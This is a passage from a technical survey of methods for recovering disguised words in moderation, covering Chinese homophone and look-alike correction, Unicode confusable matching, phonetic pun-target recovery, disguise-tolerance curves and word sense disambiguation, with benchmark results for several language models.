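| GPT-4o, instructed | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| SCOPE without that training | 0.06 | 0.02 |

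Simple-CSC is the most instructive comparison because it works so much like C2TU. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction*, combine two probabilities. A language model estimates how likely the corrected sentence is, and a "distortion model" estimates how likely someone who meant that sentence was to type the one in front of them. The distortion model is just five numbers, which they counted in examples of spelling errors:

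| Typed character compared with the intended one | Share |
|---|---|
| Identical | 96.2% |
| Same pinyin | 2.3% |
| Similar pinyin | 0.8% |
| Similar shape | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | 0.3% |

These numbers strongly bias a corrector toward leaving text unchanged. Replacing a character with another of the same pinyin carries a penalty of 96.2 / 2.3, or about 42, so the new sentence must be at least 42 times more probable. Replacing both characters of a two-character word requires the new sentence to be 42 × 42, or about 1,750, times more probable. In the invented example above, "rubbish" made the sentence only about 300 times more probable, so a corrector using these penalties would leave "spicy chicken" in place, while C2TU would replace it.

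That caution makes sense for typing errors, because most characters in ordinary writing are correct and the corrector has no list of words to look for. When Zhou and colleagues removed the distortion model and let a language model pick the most probable similar character at every position, it changed 90% of the correct sentences in one test set, compared with 8% for the full system. C2TU doesn't need the penalty because its word list already rules out nearly all possible changes.

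The list does not fully protect C2TU from wrong corrections, because language models give common words higher probability even when a rare one is right. Zhou and colleagues cite a sentence about a trip to Suzhou in Anhui province (宿州, Sùzhōu). The language model gave the much more famous Suzhou in Jiangsu province (苏州, Sūzhōu) a probability about 1,300 times higher, and their basic system wrongly changed the name. They reduced such errors by giving the typed characters more weight wherever the language model's predictions of what came next were uncertain. C2TU has no similar safeguard, so it could also wrongly change a rare surname or place name that sounds like a common word on its list.

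Spelling correctors are also trained mostly on standard prose, which is very different from abusive posts and contains few deliberate disguises. Training SCOPE on disguised toxic text raised its sentence score from 0.06 to 0.27, still well below that of C2TU, which had no such training. Ma and colleagues think SCOPE had memorised particular substitutions, whereas a graph also covers substitutions that nobody has used before.

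### Are instructed language models still this weak?

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored low for several reasons. Neither model received the word list that the test words came from. Their instructions also required a sentence of exactly the same length, and any other length counted as a failure. Language models are bad at this without specific training. In *C-LLM* (2024), a study of spelling correction, a model with 14 billion parameters that had seen only a few examples kept the right length in 23% of its answers. Training raised that to 97%. Before training, the model also often chose characters that did not sound like the ones they replaced.

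Both models also date from 2024. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RiskChainBench*, gave ten newer models 3,600 synthetic messages of the kind that lure people to gambling or fraud sites. The messages were disguised with homophones, look-alike characters, split characters and meaningless extra symbols. GPT-5.6 Sol got the wording, purpose and web address all exactly right for 73.3% of the messages, and made about one error in every 90 characters. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest rate of full reconstruction, at 16.1%.

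These results cannot be compared directly with C2TU's because the messages and scoring differ, but they show that a good current model can restore a lot of disguised text without a word list. C2TU is still faster and gives the operator more control, since it can insert only words the operator has listed, while an instructed model may rewrite anything.

Most of C2TU's results come from Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese language model from 2023. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with the newer Qwen3.5-7B, the sentence score fell from 0.70 to 0.67. They conclude that the matching and filtering steps contribute more than the choice of model.

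The choice of graph has a fairly small effect, provided that the graph is large enough. Ma and colleagues tried a general graph with 20,992 characters, about six times as many as the original. The sentence score fell from 0.70 to 0.68, a small drop because the context test rejected most of the extra candidates. An operator could therefore build one graph for the whole language and keep using it, since pronunciations change slowly, but would need to update the word list regularly.

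### Disguises that work by shape

The same two steps work for look-alikes if the links in the graph stand for similar shapes instead of similar sounds. Software can measure how similar two Chinese characters look in several ways. *DISC*, for example, uses a code that gives a digit to each of a character's four corners, and counts the digits two characters share.

Ma and colleagues replaced their homophone graph with one linking characters of similar shape and changed nothing else. On ToxiCloakCN sentences disguised with look-alike characters, C2TU's whole-sentence score was 94.9% with the larger language model and 90.0% with BERT, compared with 67.9% for Simple-CSC. In this test, C2TU chose the right character whenever it found a disguised one, probably because a character has fewer close look-alikes than sound-alikes.

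For letters and digits, the equivalent of the graph already exists. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) comes with a table of confusable characters, which maps each one to a standard representative. The Cyrillic "а", for instance, maps to the Latin "a", and the digit "1" maps to a small "l". To compare two strings, software reduces each to a "skeleton":

1. Split accented characters into a base letter and an accent.
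2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace every remaining character with its representative from the table.
4. Split accented characters again, in case the third step produced new ones.

The strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. A version of "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" has the same skeleton as the ordinary spelling, so a detector that stores the skeletons of its listed words will find it. (Text that runs from right to left needs extra steps to put the characters in the order in which readers see them.)

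A skeleton is only for comparison and should not replace the text. "A1" has the skeleton "Al", so a filter that wrote skeletons back into messages would corrupt numbers. When a word in the message has the same skeleton as a listed word, the detector should insert the listed word.

The table doesn't show how closely characters resemble each other, and the Unicode Consortium warns that the comparison can be too inclusive. If character A resembles B and B resembles C, all three count as confusable, even if A and C look rather different. Many ordinary Cyrillic words consist entirely of letters with Latin look-alikes, so a detector that treated every such word as a disguise would flag a lot of legitimate Russian or Ukrainian text. Checking whether the surrounding text is in the same script would prevent many of these errors.

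A writer can disguise a Chinese character by splitting it into its parts, such as writing 力口 for 加 ("add"), or by building the parts from symbols of another script. Neither C2TU nor a simple character table can undo this. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both disguises on 12 language models that judged whether Chinese posts were harmful. Two people identified 99.1% of the altered characters without any context. The models still judged correctly only 75.7% of the posts they had judged correctly in their original form.

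Overall accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points, because some wrong decisions became right when the text changed. A detector's accuracy can look fairly stable even when many of its decisions flip. The share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of harmless posts that they flagged rose by 4.7 points. Disguising the words that mattered for the verdict hurt detection more than disguising the words around them.

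Since the disguise relies on how characters look, one remedy is to show the model a picture of the text. This helped with symbols from other scripts, where models kept 80.7% of their correct decisions with pictures and 76.2% with text. It seemed to hurt with split characters, where they kept 78.1% with pictures and 83.6% with text. The comparison is rough because only 10 of the 12 models accept pictures.

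Wang and colleagues also had each model output its reading of the characters, its interpretation of the writer's message, and its verdict. Errors appeared at all three stages. Models read the text and recovered the message adequately but still gave the wrong verdict in 26.5% to 38.9% of all cases, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the first two stages. Many of those errors have little to do with disguise, since the models judged only about 65% of the original posts correctly.

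### What the method misses

C2TU can restore only the words on its list. It finds new disguises of those words but misses new insults and code words, and improving the graph or the language model would not change this.

The surface word and the target word must also have the same number of characters. "Newspaper eat" fails this condition even after translation into Chinese, because bào chī has two characters and bù hǎo chī ("not tasty") has three. Fast speech often merges syllables like this, as in jiàngzǐ (酱紫) for zhèyàngzi (这样子, "like this"). These disguises are hard for other methods too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four language models could restore 365 homophones from Chinese social media. All four did worst when the disguise had fewer characters than the target word, and the two small models failed on every such example.

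Ma and colleagues list split characters, emojis and puns across languages as further disguises that C2TU does not handle. A detector could deal with some of these before matching begins, for instance by using a table of character parts to join 力 and 口 into 加. The graph also has no link between "h" and "f", so C2TU would miss huī cháng for fēicháng ("very"), even if "very" were on the list. Adding links for every loose resemblance would produce many more false candidates, and the graph could not rank them because it records only whether two sounds match.

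Sometimes C2TU finds the disguise but picks the wrong word. In one error, the disguise replaced the second character of "girls" (女生, nǚshēng) with 省, which can be read as shěng or xǐng. The first reading leads back to "girls", but the second leads to "women" (女性, nǚxìng), and both versions of C2TU chose "women". The mistake hardly changes the meaning here, but a similar mistake with other pairs of words could.

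A disguise that reads naturally, like "fried chicken" in the coded reviews, can also defeat the context test. "Their speciality is spicy chicken" is probably more likely than "Their speciality is rubbish", so C2TU would keep "spicy chicken" even if the writer meant "rubbish". Ma, Feng and colleagues found a similar weakness in all four of their language models, which restored homophones less often when the surface word had a meaning of its own.

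Popular disguises may create another version of this problem. A language model that has read millions of posts calling things "spicy chicken" will have learned that people write this about bad phones and films. It will then give the surface word a higher probability in the contexts where it is a disguise, which shrinks the difference between the two sentences. Ma and colleagues did not test this, but a separate table of well-known disguises would be an easy precaution.

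More context can help when a sentence is too short to show which word was meant. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, somebody had typed 未挨前兆 (roughly "without being near any prior warnings") instead of 胃癌前兆 ("early signs of stomach cancer"). Their system found the right correction only after they put "A patient asks:" in front. Across a set of medical questions, the same prefix raised their best model's sentence F1 from 0.66 to 0.71. C2TU also compares the probabilities of sentences, so an operator could give it a thread's title or the previous message in the same way. This would help with "spicy chicken" under a post about phones, but under a restaurant's menu it would make the literal reading even more probable.

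## When the sound or spelling only roughly matches

A detector that accepts only exact homophones misses "seggs" for "sex". If the operator allows one sound to differ, the detector finds "sex", but it matches "corn" with "born" and "horn" as well as "porn". C2TU, the Chinese system with the homophone graph, has the same problem because it can't mark looser links as weaker.

Near matches greatly outnumber exact ones. *Words at Play* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of spoken puns, cites estimates that exact homophones make up only 2–3% of English vocabulary, while a four-letter word has about ten close neighbours in sound. A detector for near matches therefore needs to measure how closely two words match in sound or spelling and weigh that against the context. Much of the work on this problem comes from research on puns, because a reader has to recover the target word from the surface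 word to get the joke.

### What makes a target word recoverable

In his 2003 linguistics dissertation, *Paronomasic puns*, Hempelmann asked how much a pun can differ from its target and still let readers recover it. One of his examples is "bang", which can stand for a noise and, less exactly, for a bank. His basic idea was to penalize each mismatch between the two words and add up the penalties. A computer could then compare the word in the text with every word in a dictionary and rank those with lower totals higher.

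In Hempelmann's account, meaning and grammar affect what a reader can recover, as well as sound. *What's in a pun?* (Palmann, 2022) describes his comparison of this process with ordinary listening, in which people combine what they hear with what they expect somebody to say. Hempelmann called the words around a pun its "torso". The torso is often part of a proverb, title or set phrase, and readers who know the phrase can supply the missing word even when the sound is a poor match.

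Palmann cites a 1974 study of French puns by Franz Josef Hausmann, who found that the pun and the target never differed by more than four sounds. A detector could not use this limit as it stands, because four changes would replace every sound in "corn". A simple count also treats all changes as equal, although some make the target much harder to recognize than others.

### Learning the cost of each change

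Jaech, Koncel-Kedziorski and Ostendorf (2016), in *Phonological Pun-derstanding*, estimated the costs from real puns and built a program that uses them to recover targets. Given a surface word and its sentence, the program looks for the target that maximises

P(surface | target) × P(target in this sentence)

The first probability comes from a phonetic edit model, which estimates how likely a punster is to turn the target's sounds into those of the surface word. The second comes from a language model. Simple-CSC, the Chinese spelling corrector, divides the problem in the same way, but it uses five numbers to cover all errors, while the phonetic edit model has a separate probability for each pair of sounds.

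To learn these probabilities, Jaech and colleagues used 1,182 pairs of puns and targets from Hempelmann's dissertation. Nobody had to tell the program which sounds corresponded:

1. The program starts by assuming that a sound is ten times as likely to stay the same as to undergo any particular change.
2. It lines up each pun with its target in the way that these probabilities favour, never matching a vowel with a consonant.
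3. It counts how often each sound changed into each other sound, or disappeared, and revises the probabilities.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with the revised numbers.

The likelihood of a sound substitution depends on its direction. Punsters often replace "th" with "t", as in "I lost my temper in a fit of whiskey" (for "fifth"), but they rarely do the reverse. A "th" in the target word is more likely to become "t" than to stay "th". It also becomes "t" much more often than "f", although "f" sounds more like "th". Jaech and colleagues suggest that this is because speakers of many English dialects pronounce "th" as "t", so readers have already heard the substitution. An ordinary similarity measure would not capture the effect of direction, since it gives the same distance both ways.

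The program searches for targets with weighted finite-state transducers. A transducer is a network that reads one string and writes another, with a cost for each step. Four operations follow one another:

1. A pronunciation dictionary turns the surface word into a string of sounds.
2. The phonetic edit model expands this into many strings that the writer might have started from, each with its cost.
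3. The dictionary, used in reverse, turns these strings into words, and the program discards the least likely ones.
4. The language model scores each remaining candidate between the words on either side.

The costs are negative logarithms of probabilities, so adding costs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The program chooses the candidate with the lowest total.

This design avoids two of C2TU's restrictions. The operator doesn't have to list the targets in advance, because any of the 36,175 words in the language model's vocabulary can be a target. The target can also have more or fewer words than the surface text, so the program can get from "no bell" to "Nobel" or from "sediment" to "said he meant". If the surface word is not in the dictionary, as with "seggs", other software guesses its pronunciation.

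### From "granite" to "granted"

One of the paper's examples is "Don't take geologists for granite", in which the surface word "granite" replaces the target "granted". The table lines up the two words in a common American pronunciation, with ə for the weak vowel in their second syllables. The phonetic edit model works from the target to the surface word.

| "granted" | "granite" | Change |
|---|---|---|
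| g | g | None |
| r | r | None |
| a | a | None |
| n | n | None |
| t | – | Dropped |
| ə | ə | None |
| d | t | d becomes t |

The two changes are dropping a t and turning a d into a t, and their penalties are added together. The five unchanged sounds also add a little to the total, because the model gives each of them some chance of changing.

"Planet" and "grant it" are each two changes away from "granite", so a program that only counted changes would rank them equally. Turning "planet" into "granite" changes p to g and l to r, while one of the changes for "grant it" only weakens a vowel. The following weights are invented to show how a program would choose between them.

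| Candidate | Cost of the sounds | Cost of the wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "for grant it" | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| "for granted" | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| "for planet" | 10 | 12 | 22 |

"Grant it" is the best match in sound, but "for granted" is so common that it wins easily.

This program used a simple language model, trained on 230 million words of Reddit comments, that predicts each word from the two before it. In the geologist joke, "for" is enough context, even though "take" is too far away to count. The program failed on "A Freudian slip is where you say one thing but mean your mother", where the target is "another", because the helpful words "one thing" are too far from the pun. A current language model uses the whole sentence, so it would not have this limitation.

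### How many targets the program recovered

Jaech and colleagues tested the program on 75 puns from joke websites, friends and colleagues. About a third were exact homophones. The program was given the word or words that formed the pun and had to identify the exact target.

| Method | Exact | Inexact | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 13.0% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| Learned sound costs alone | 43.5% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
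| Learned sound costs and language model | 73.9% | 65.4% | 68.0% |

A detector needs both a language model and information about sound to reliably recover the target of an inexact pun. The language model alone finds the target only when the pun is part of a familiar expression, and sound alone leaves too many candidates.

Recovery also depends on the quality of the costs. When the researchers replaced their learned costs with a preliminary table from Hempelmann's dissertation and kept the language model, the program recovered only 29.3% of the targets. It had often discarded the right word before the language model could score it.

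They also tried accounting for stress. In the training puns, a consonant at the start of a stressed syllable changed 40.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% for sounds in unstressed syllables or at the end of a syllable. ("Corn" for "porn" changes a consonant at the start of a stressed syllable.) Adjusting the penalties for sound changes to reflect this moved the right answer up the list for five puns, including "you've seen a mall", where the simpler version had ranked "immoral" above "'em all". The share of targets ranked first stayed at 68.0%.

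With only 75 puns, each one accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so the gap between exact and inexact puns could easily be chance. Real posts would also be harder, because a detector has to find the suspicious word first, and a disguised word in an ordinary post often has no proverb or set phrase around it. The training puns came mostly from a 1977 dictionary of puns, so the costs learned from them may not suit today's disguises. An operator with a large enough collection of confirmed disguises could learn new costs the same way.

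### Do closer puns work better?

If similar sounds make a target easier to recover, they might also make a pun funnier. Palmann and Miller (2025), in an article also called *What's in a pun?*, tested this on 2,718 written puns that crowd workers had compared in pairs for funniness. They measured the distance between pun and target in four ways, from a plain count of edits to measures based on how the mouth forms each sound.

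Closer puns were slightly funnier according to two of the four measures. ALINE, which uses detailed information about speech sounds, gave the stronger correlation of −0.165, where −1 would mean that the ranking by distance exactly reversed the ranking by funniness. The plain edit count gave −0.089, and the other two measures showed no significant relationship. More than half of the puns were homographic, so the surface and target words usually sounded identical. The correlations may therefore partly reflect a preference for homographic puns, which scored higher on average.

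The study provides little guidance for choosing a detector's distance measure, because it did not test whether readers recovered the target. A reader may recover the target instantly and still find the joke dull.

### Exact and inexact puns in speech

Su, Zhong and colleagues measured how well software recovers a pun's target word by asking ten models that accept audio to name it. Their benchmark, APUN-Bench, has 4,434 audio clips. Most are synthetic readings of written puns and ordinary sentences, and the rest include recordings from a pun competition.

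All ten models did better on exact homophones than on inexact ones in the synthetic clips. GPT4o-Audio, for example, recovered 85.2% of the exact targets and 59.1% of the inexact ones. Nine of the models also did better on exact puns in the real recordings, but SALMONN did slightly better on inexact ones (18.4% against 16.4%). The real recordings included only 72 exact puns, so a difference that small means little.

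Su, Zhong and colleagues also had one program transcribe the speech and another interpret the transcript. In the synthetic clips, the combination that did best on exact puns recovered 98.4% of their targets, but only 67.0% of the targets of inexact puns. When the match is exact, as with "weak" and "week", the two words sound the same, so the software only has to choose between a few spellings. The same would be true of a detector that converted written text to sounds. When the match is inexact, the sounds differ from those of the intended word, and the detector still has to search for it.

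### Ranking a long list of candidates

Models often identify the pun word but fail to name its target, the unwritten word it evokes. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested nine language-model setups on Chinese puns based on exact homophones. All nine located the pun more than 90% of the time but recovered the target much less often, while three native speakers got nearly everything right. *I See What You Did There* (2026) tested puns that combine pictures and captions. One small model mentioned the pun word in 90.1% of its explanations but the target in only 40.7%.

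One remedy is to give the model a list of similar-sounding words. *PunGraph* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a network of 46,208 English words with 760,312 links between similar-sounding pairs, or about 16 links for every word. The language model first suggests a target without help. If the suggestion is wrong and sounds too unlike the pun, the system looks up the pun's neighbours in the network and asks the model to choose one that fits the sentence.

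On a standard set of 1,098 heterographic puns, this raised the F1 of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, from 0.37 to 0.59, and that of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger one, from 0.74 to 0.83. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide which suggestions the model should reconsider. A detector in real use would probably gain less, because without those answers it would also reconsider some correct suggestions and might replace them with wrong ones.

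Most of the small model's remaining errors came from choosing a wrong word from the list. The right word was missing from the list in only 19% of these errors. Looser matching would recover some of those missing words but lengthen every list, so a detector should rank the candidates by sound before it considers the context.

Yue and colleagues provide a simple way to measure how similar Chinese syllables sound. They divide each syllable into an opening consonant, the rest of the syllable and a tone, and count how many of the three parts match. Gāo ("cake") and gào ("tell") share two parts, while gāo and gǒu ("dog") share only one. Huī cháng, the disguise of fēicháng ("very") that C2TU misses, matches the original in one part of the first syllable and all three of the second, or four out of six. Many unrelated words would score just as well, so a detector would still need the context to choose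 the right one.

### How much disguise can a text carry?

A writer can also disguise several words in one sentence, which makes it harder for both readers and filters to understand. Fillies and colleagues tried to measure the effects on readers and filters separately, using disguised COVID-19 misinformation. They disguised 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words each in seven ways, including phonetic changes such as "Kovit" for "Covid". They applied each kind of disguise at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the words, which produced 700 items.

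Seven language models classified each item as misinformation or not (the detection task) and guessed its original wording (the reconstruction task). The reconstruction task served as a proxy for human understanding.

Fillies and colleagues expected both abilities to follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays high at first, drops and then levels off near zero:

share still correct at level d = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − x₀)))

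Here k sets how steeply the curve falls, and x₀ is the level at which it reaches one half. For GPT-4o-mini's detection of sentences with code words, the best fit was k = 1.48 and x₀ = 2.71. The curve then gives these values:

| Code words in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences still detected, according to the curve | 98% | 93% | 74% | 39% | 13% | 3% |

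The fit is only approximate, since the measured figure at four code words was 20%.

The researchers define "majority understandable modulation" as the amount of disguise ("modulation") beyond which most of an audience can no longer follow most of a message. They estimate it from the halfway points of the individual models. Below this level, a message may escape a filter while most readers still understand it. The level depends on the audience, because people who share background knowledge can follow heavier disguises.

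The halfway points for GPT-4o-mini were very different for code words and phonetic changes.

| Disguise | Detection falls to half | Reconstruction falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 changes | 0.85 changes |
| Phonetic changes | 5.2 changes | Not within the five levels tested |

These figures are less exact than they look. Each curve is based on six points, one for each of the five levels and one for the undisguised sentences. Code words come in whole numbers, so 0.85 means only that reconstruction dropped below half somewhere between no code words and one. The 5.2 is above the highest level tested, and another table in the same paper gives 3.7 instead of 2.7. In the reconstruction task, the halfway points for Mistral and Qwen, two unrelated models, are identical to four decimal places for five of the seven disguises, which suggests a copying error.

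GPT-4o-mini kept flagging sentences with code words after it could no longer decode the words, probably because the rest of the sentence revealed the subject. Three code words in a twelve-word sentence leave nine ordinary words, which may be enough to show that the sentence makes a false claim about masks or vaccines. Detection is also scored on whole sentences, while reconstruction is scored on the disguised words. Flagging a sentence therefore isn't evidence that the model understood the code word in it, and the same model might miss that code word in a sentence with fewer clues.

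The model may also have flagged some sentences because they looked odd. All 700 items were misinformation, so the study measured recall but not false alarms. A model that called every strange sentence misinformation would have had a perfect score. To rule this out, an operator would have to add harmless sentences with the same disguises to the test.

Human readers might also give quite different results. The researchers made up the disguises, so no model could have learned these code words from a community that used them. Members of a group that has used a code word for months would understand it at once, and their halfway point would be much higher than 0.85. All the sentences were in English and about COVID-19, a subject covered heavily in language models' training data.

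For phonetic changes, the pattern was reversed. At the highest level, GPT-4o-mini could still reconstruct most of the changed words, but its fitted detection rate had fallen to about 54%. It could apparently recover words that it did not use when it judged the sentence directly. A filter might therefore catch more of these posts if it restored the text before judging it, although Fillies and colleagues did not test the two steps together.

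## Choosing between the known meanings of a word

Some disguises involve no unusual spelling or sound. "Weed" is an ordinary word, so a detector has to work out from the context whether the writer means a garden plant or a drug. Researchers call this word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing from a list of a word's known meanings the one that fits the context.

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, write the task as a formula. For a word w in a context c, with listed senses s₁, s₂ and so on, the system should return

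s* = argmax P(sᵢ | w, c)

which means the sense that is most probable given the word and its context. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate that probability.

For English, the list of senses usually comes from WordNet, a dictionary database that gives each sense a short definition. WordNet makes very fine distinctions. It has 17 senses for the noun "field" and separates a week that starts on Sunday from any other seven days in a row. A content filter rarely needs that much detail, and two senses might be enough for "weed".

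The simplest method is to ignore the context and always choose a word's most common sense. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) found in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* that this was right for 61.6% of 4,861 words in their test set. But it would miss most disguises, because the hidden sense is usually the rarer one.

### The Lesk method

In 1986 Michael Lesk proposed a method that needs only a dictionary. It relies on the fact that dictionaries tend to define related words with some of the same words, as Pedersen (2017) explains in *Duluth at SemEval-2017 Task 7*. A basic version has four steps:

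1. Look up the definition of each sense of the word.
2. Remove words such as "a" and "of" from the definitions and the context.
3. Count the words that each definition shares with the context.
4. Choose the sense with the highest count.

In the sentence "I used to be a banker but I lost interest", the context of "interest" after the second step consists of "used", "banker" and "lost". The table shows the scores of the two relevant senses, with the WordNet definitions that Miller, Hempelmann and Gurevych (2017) quote in *SemEval-2017 Task 7*.

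| Sense of "interest" | Definition | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | "a sense of concern with and curiosity about someone or something" | None | 0 |
| Charge on a loan | "a fixed charge for borrowing money; usually a percentage of the amount borrowed" | None | 0 |

The result is a tie at zero. If the second step had kept "a" and the program had counted every occurrence in the definitions, the loan sense would have won two to one, only because its definition contains "a" twice.

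Ties like this are common because definitions and sentences are both short. One remedy is to add the definitions of the surrounding words to the context. If a dictionary defined "banker" as "a person who lends money for a living", the context would then contain "money", which also appears in the definition of the loan sense, so that sense would win one to zero. A later version of the method, extended gloss overlap, also adds the definitions of words that WordNet lists as related, such as broader and narrower terms.

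### Comparing vectors

Lesk's method doesn't count related words, such as "banker" and "borrowing", as a match. Vectors can solve this problem. A vector is a list of numbers that describes how a word is used, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Banker" and "borrowing" probably both appear near "loan" and "debt", so their vectors would be fairly close.

One method Pedersen used averages the vectors of all the words in a definition, then compares two averages by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. In this method, a word has the same vector wherever it appears. Newer software uses contextual vectors, which a language model such as BERT computes for each use of a word from the whole sentence. "Weed" therefore gets one vector in a post about lawns and another in a post about smoking.

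A bi-encoder chooses a word's sense by comparing vectors. One part turns the word in its sentence into a vector, and the other does the same for each definition. The system learns in training to place each use of a word close to the right definition, then picks the nearest definition for each new use. Philippov and colleagues built a small bi-encoder, Glite LENS, which chose correctly for 90.5% of the words in their test set. That score may be slightly too high, because a language model that labelled Glite LENS's training data also helped decide which test labels needed correction.

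Bi-encoders are cheap to run, partly because an operator can compute the vectors for the definitions once and store them. Disambiguating a million words with Glite LENS costs about $0.13, so a platform could afford to check suspicious words in every message.

### Asking a language model to choose

A general-purpose language model can do the same task when it is written as a multiple-choice question. In an example from *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2025), the prompt contains the sentence "The traffic light turned yellow" and a numbered list of meanings for "turn", including turning, becoming and submitting. The model replies with a number. Philippov and colleagues used a longer prompt, which added the five sentences before the target sentence and the one after it, as well as synonyms and example sentences for each meaning.

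| Method | Correct on the test set of Philippov and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Always the most common sense | 61.6% |
| BEM, a bi-encoder from 2020 | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% |
| Glite LENS | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% |

Claude Fable 5 (95.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.9%) did about as well as GPT-5.5, with no statistically significant differences between the three. Most of their remaining errors involved very fine distinctions. When the researchers merged closely related senses, all three models scored about 98.7%.

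These scores depend on corrected labels. GPT-5.5's answers would have scored only 85.4% against the labels used since 2017. Part of the improvement came from three lexicographers, who reviewed 363 disputed labels and changed 211. They reviewed a label only if several versions of GPT-5.5 gave a different answer, which gives language models some advantage. The lexicographers also often disagreed with each other about these words, so a few percent of the test may have no clear right answer.

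The task would be harder for a filter than it was in this test, because the researchers told the models which word to examine and gave them a list of meanings that almost always included the right one. Disguises also tend to use unusual senses, and *Inspicio* (2026) notes in a review of earlier studies that even the strongest models make mistakes on rare ones.

Listing a word's senses helps the model. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues gave six open models pairs of sentences and asked whether a word had the same meaning in both. For words with clearly distinct senses, average accuracy was 74.9% without a list of senses and 81.0% with one. Without the list, models often drew distinctions that people would not. For instance, one model answered that "club" had different meanings for a social club and a decision-making body, although people had labelled both as organised groups. The list may also have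 helped by giving the models more information about the word. Either way, an operator should probably give the model a short list of clearly different meanings.

### When a word has two meanings at once

Lesk's method chose the loan sense of "interest" once the context included a definition of "banker". But the speaker in the joke also became bored with banking, so the curiosity sense is right too. The word "lost" points to that second sense, but Lesk's method misses this clue because it only counts shared words and doesn't account for "lost interest" being a common phrase.

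Every method that returns a single sense has this problem. Miller and colleagues note that word sense disambiguation traditionally assumes a writer intends one unambiguous meaning for each word, whereas a punster deliberately intends two. Pedersen noticed that one meaning of a pun usually fits the words next to it, while the other is related to a word earlier in the sentence. In "I'd like to tell you a chemistry joke but I'm afraid of your reaction", "afraid of your" fits an emotional reaction and "chemistry" fits a chemical one.

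Most words in most sentences have only one intended meaning, so a detector that always returned the two highest-scoring senses would usually add a wrong one. It could instead return both only when their scores are close. But close scores may also mean that the method cannot tell the senses apart, a limitation that Pedersen acknowledges.

This matters to a moderator when one of the two meanings breaks a rule. If a writer makes a sexual pun on an innocent word and the detector returns only the innocent meaning, the filter lets the post through.

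### The 2017 pun competition

Miller and colleagues organised the first competition for software that interprets puns, SemEval-2017 Task 7, and ten teams took part. SemEval is a series of shared tests for language software. The organisers collected 2,250 short texts for homographic puns, such as the banker joke, and 1,780 for heterographic puns, such as "weak" for "week". About 71% of the texts in each set contained a pun. The rest were mostly other jokes and sayings, such as "What if there were no hypothetical questions?"

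There were three tasks:

1. Detect whether a text contains a pun.
2. Locate the word that carries the pun.
3. Interpret the pun by choosing the right WordNet sense for each of its two meanings.

For the third task, the organisers marked the pun word and kept only puns whose meanings were both in WordNet. This left 1,298 homographic and 1,098 heterographic puns. The table compares the best F1 of any official entry with that of a simple rule.

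| Task and simple rule | Homographic, best entry | Homographic, simple rule | Heterographic, best entry | Heterographic, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect (call every text a pun) | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.833 |
| Locate (choose the last word) | 0.663 | 0.470 | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Interpret (choose the most common senses) | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.077 | 0.071 |

The detection scores look good only because most of the texts contained puns. Calling every text a pun gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.71, and therefore an F1 of 0.833, which is higher than the best official entry for homographic puns. (The organisers compared the entries with random guessing instead, which scored 0.588.)

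The best entry for homographic puns was Pedersen's Duluth system. It ran a program that chooses word senses on each text four times, with slightly different settings, such as a wide or narrow context. If more than two of the chosen senses changed between runs, the system labeled the text a pun. It labeled about 80% of the texts as puns. A detector could use the same signal to find words whose meaning is in doubt, but it would need another method to find out why.

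Several teams located puns using patterns in how people write jokes. The best entry for heterographic puns, from the University of Waterloo, considered only words in the second half of a text, because the punchline normally comes last. This rule would not work for content moderation, since a disguised word can be anywhere in an ordinary post.

Interpretation had by far the lowest scores. A system named BuzzSaw split each text where the two parts had the least in common, then chose a sense of the pun word separately for each part. The banker joke might split into "I used to be a banker" and "but I lost interest", with a different sense of "interest" fitting each half. BuzzSaw's F1 was only 0.154. An older program by Miller and Gurevych, which ran a version of Lesk's method and kept the two best senses, scored 0.160, slightly better than every entry.

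The scores were low partly because a system had to get both meanings right. If it chose each meaning correctly 40% of the time, independently of the other, it would get both right only 16% of the time. WordNet's fine distinctions between senses also made each choice harder.

### Puns whose second word is not on the list

Heterographic puns were even harder to interpret. One of Pedersen's examples is "The best angle from which to solve a problem is the try angle". A detector that looks up "try" and "angle" will find only the senses of those two words. It has to recover the target word, "triangle", from its sound before it can choose between that word's senses.

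The Duluth system tried two ways of finding the target word. The first added every WordNet word one letter away from the pun word. It missed the pun in "The dentist had a bad day at the orifice", because "orifice" is two letter changes away from "office". It interpreted about 3% of the heterographic puns correctly.

The second used an online service to find words with similar sounds, spellings or meanings. This produced so many candidates that the system could rarely identify the right one, and it interpreted only about one of the 1,098 puns correctly. Pedersen suggested using a language model to narrow down the candidates, as more recent systems do.

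### Language models and familiar jokes

Language models are much better at puns than the 2017 systems were, but some of their apparent skill comes from recognising how jokes are usually worded. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) studied a cleaned-up version of the 2017 data and identified six wordings that often signal a pun. One is "Old … never die, they just …", as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Of 173 test texts with one of these wordings, 171 were puns, so a model could do well on these texts without understanding the jokes.

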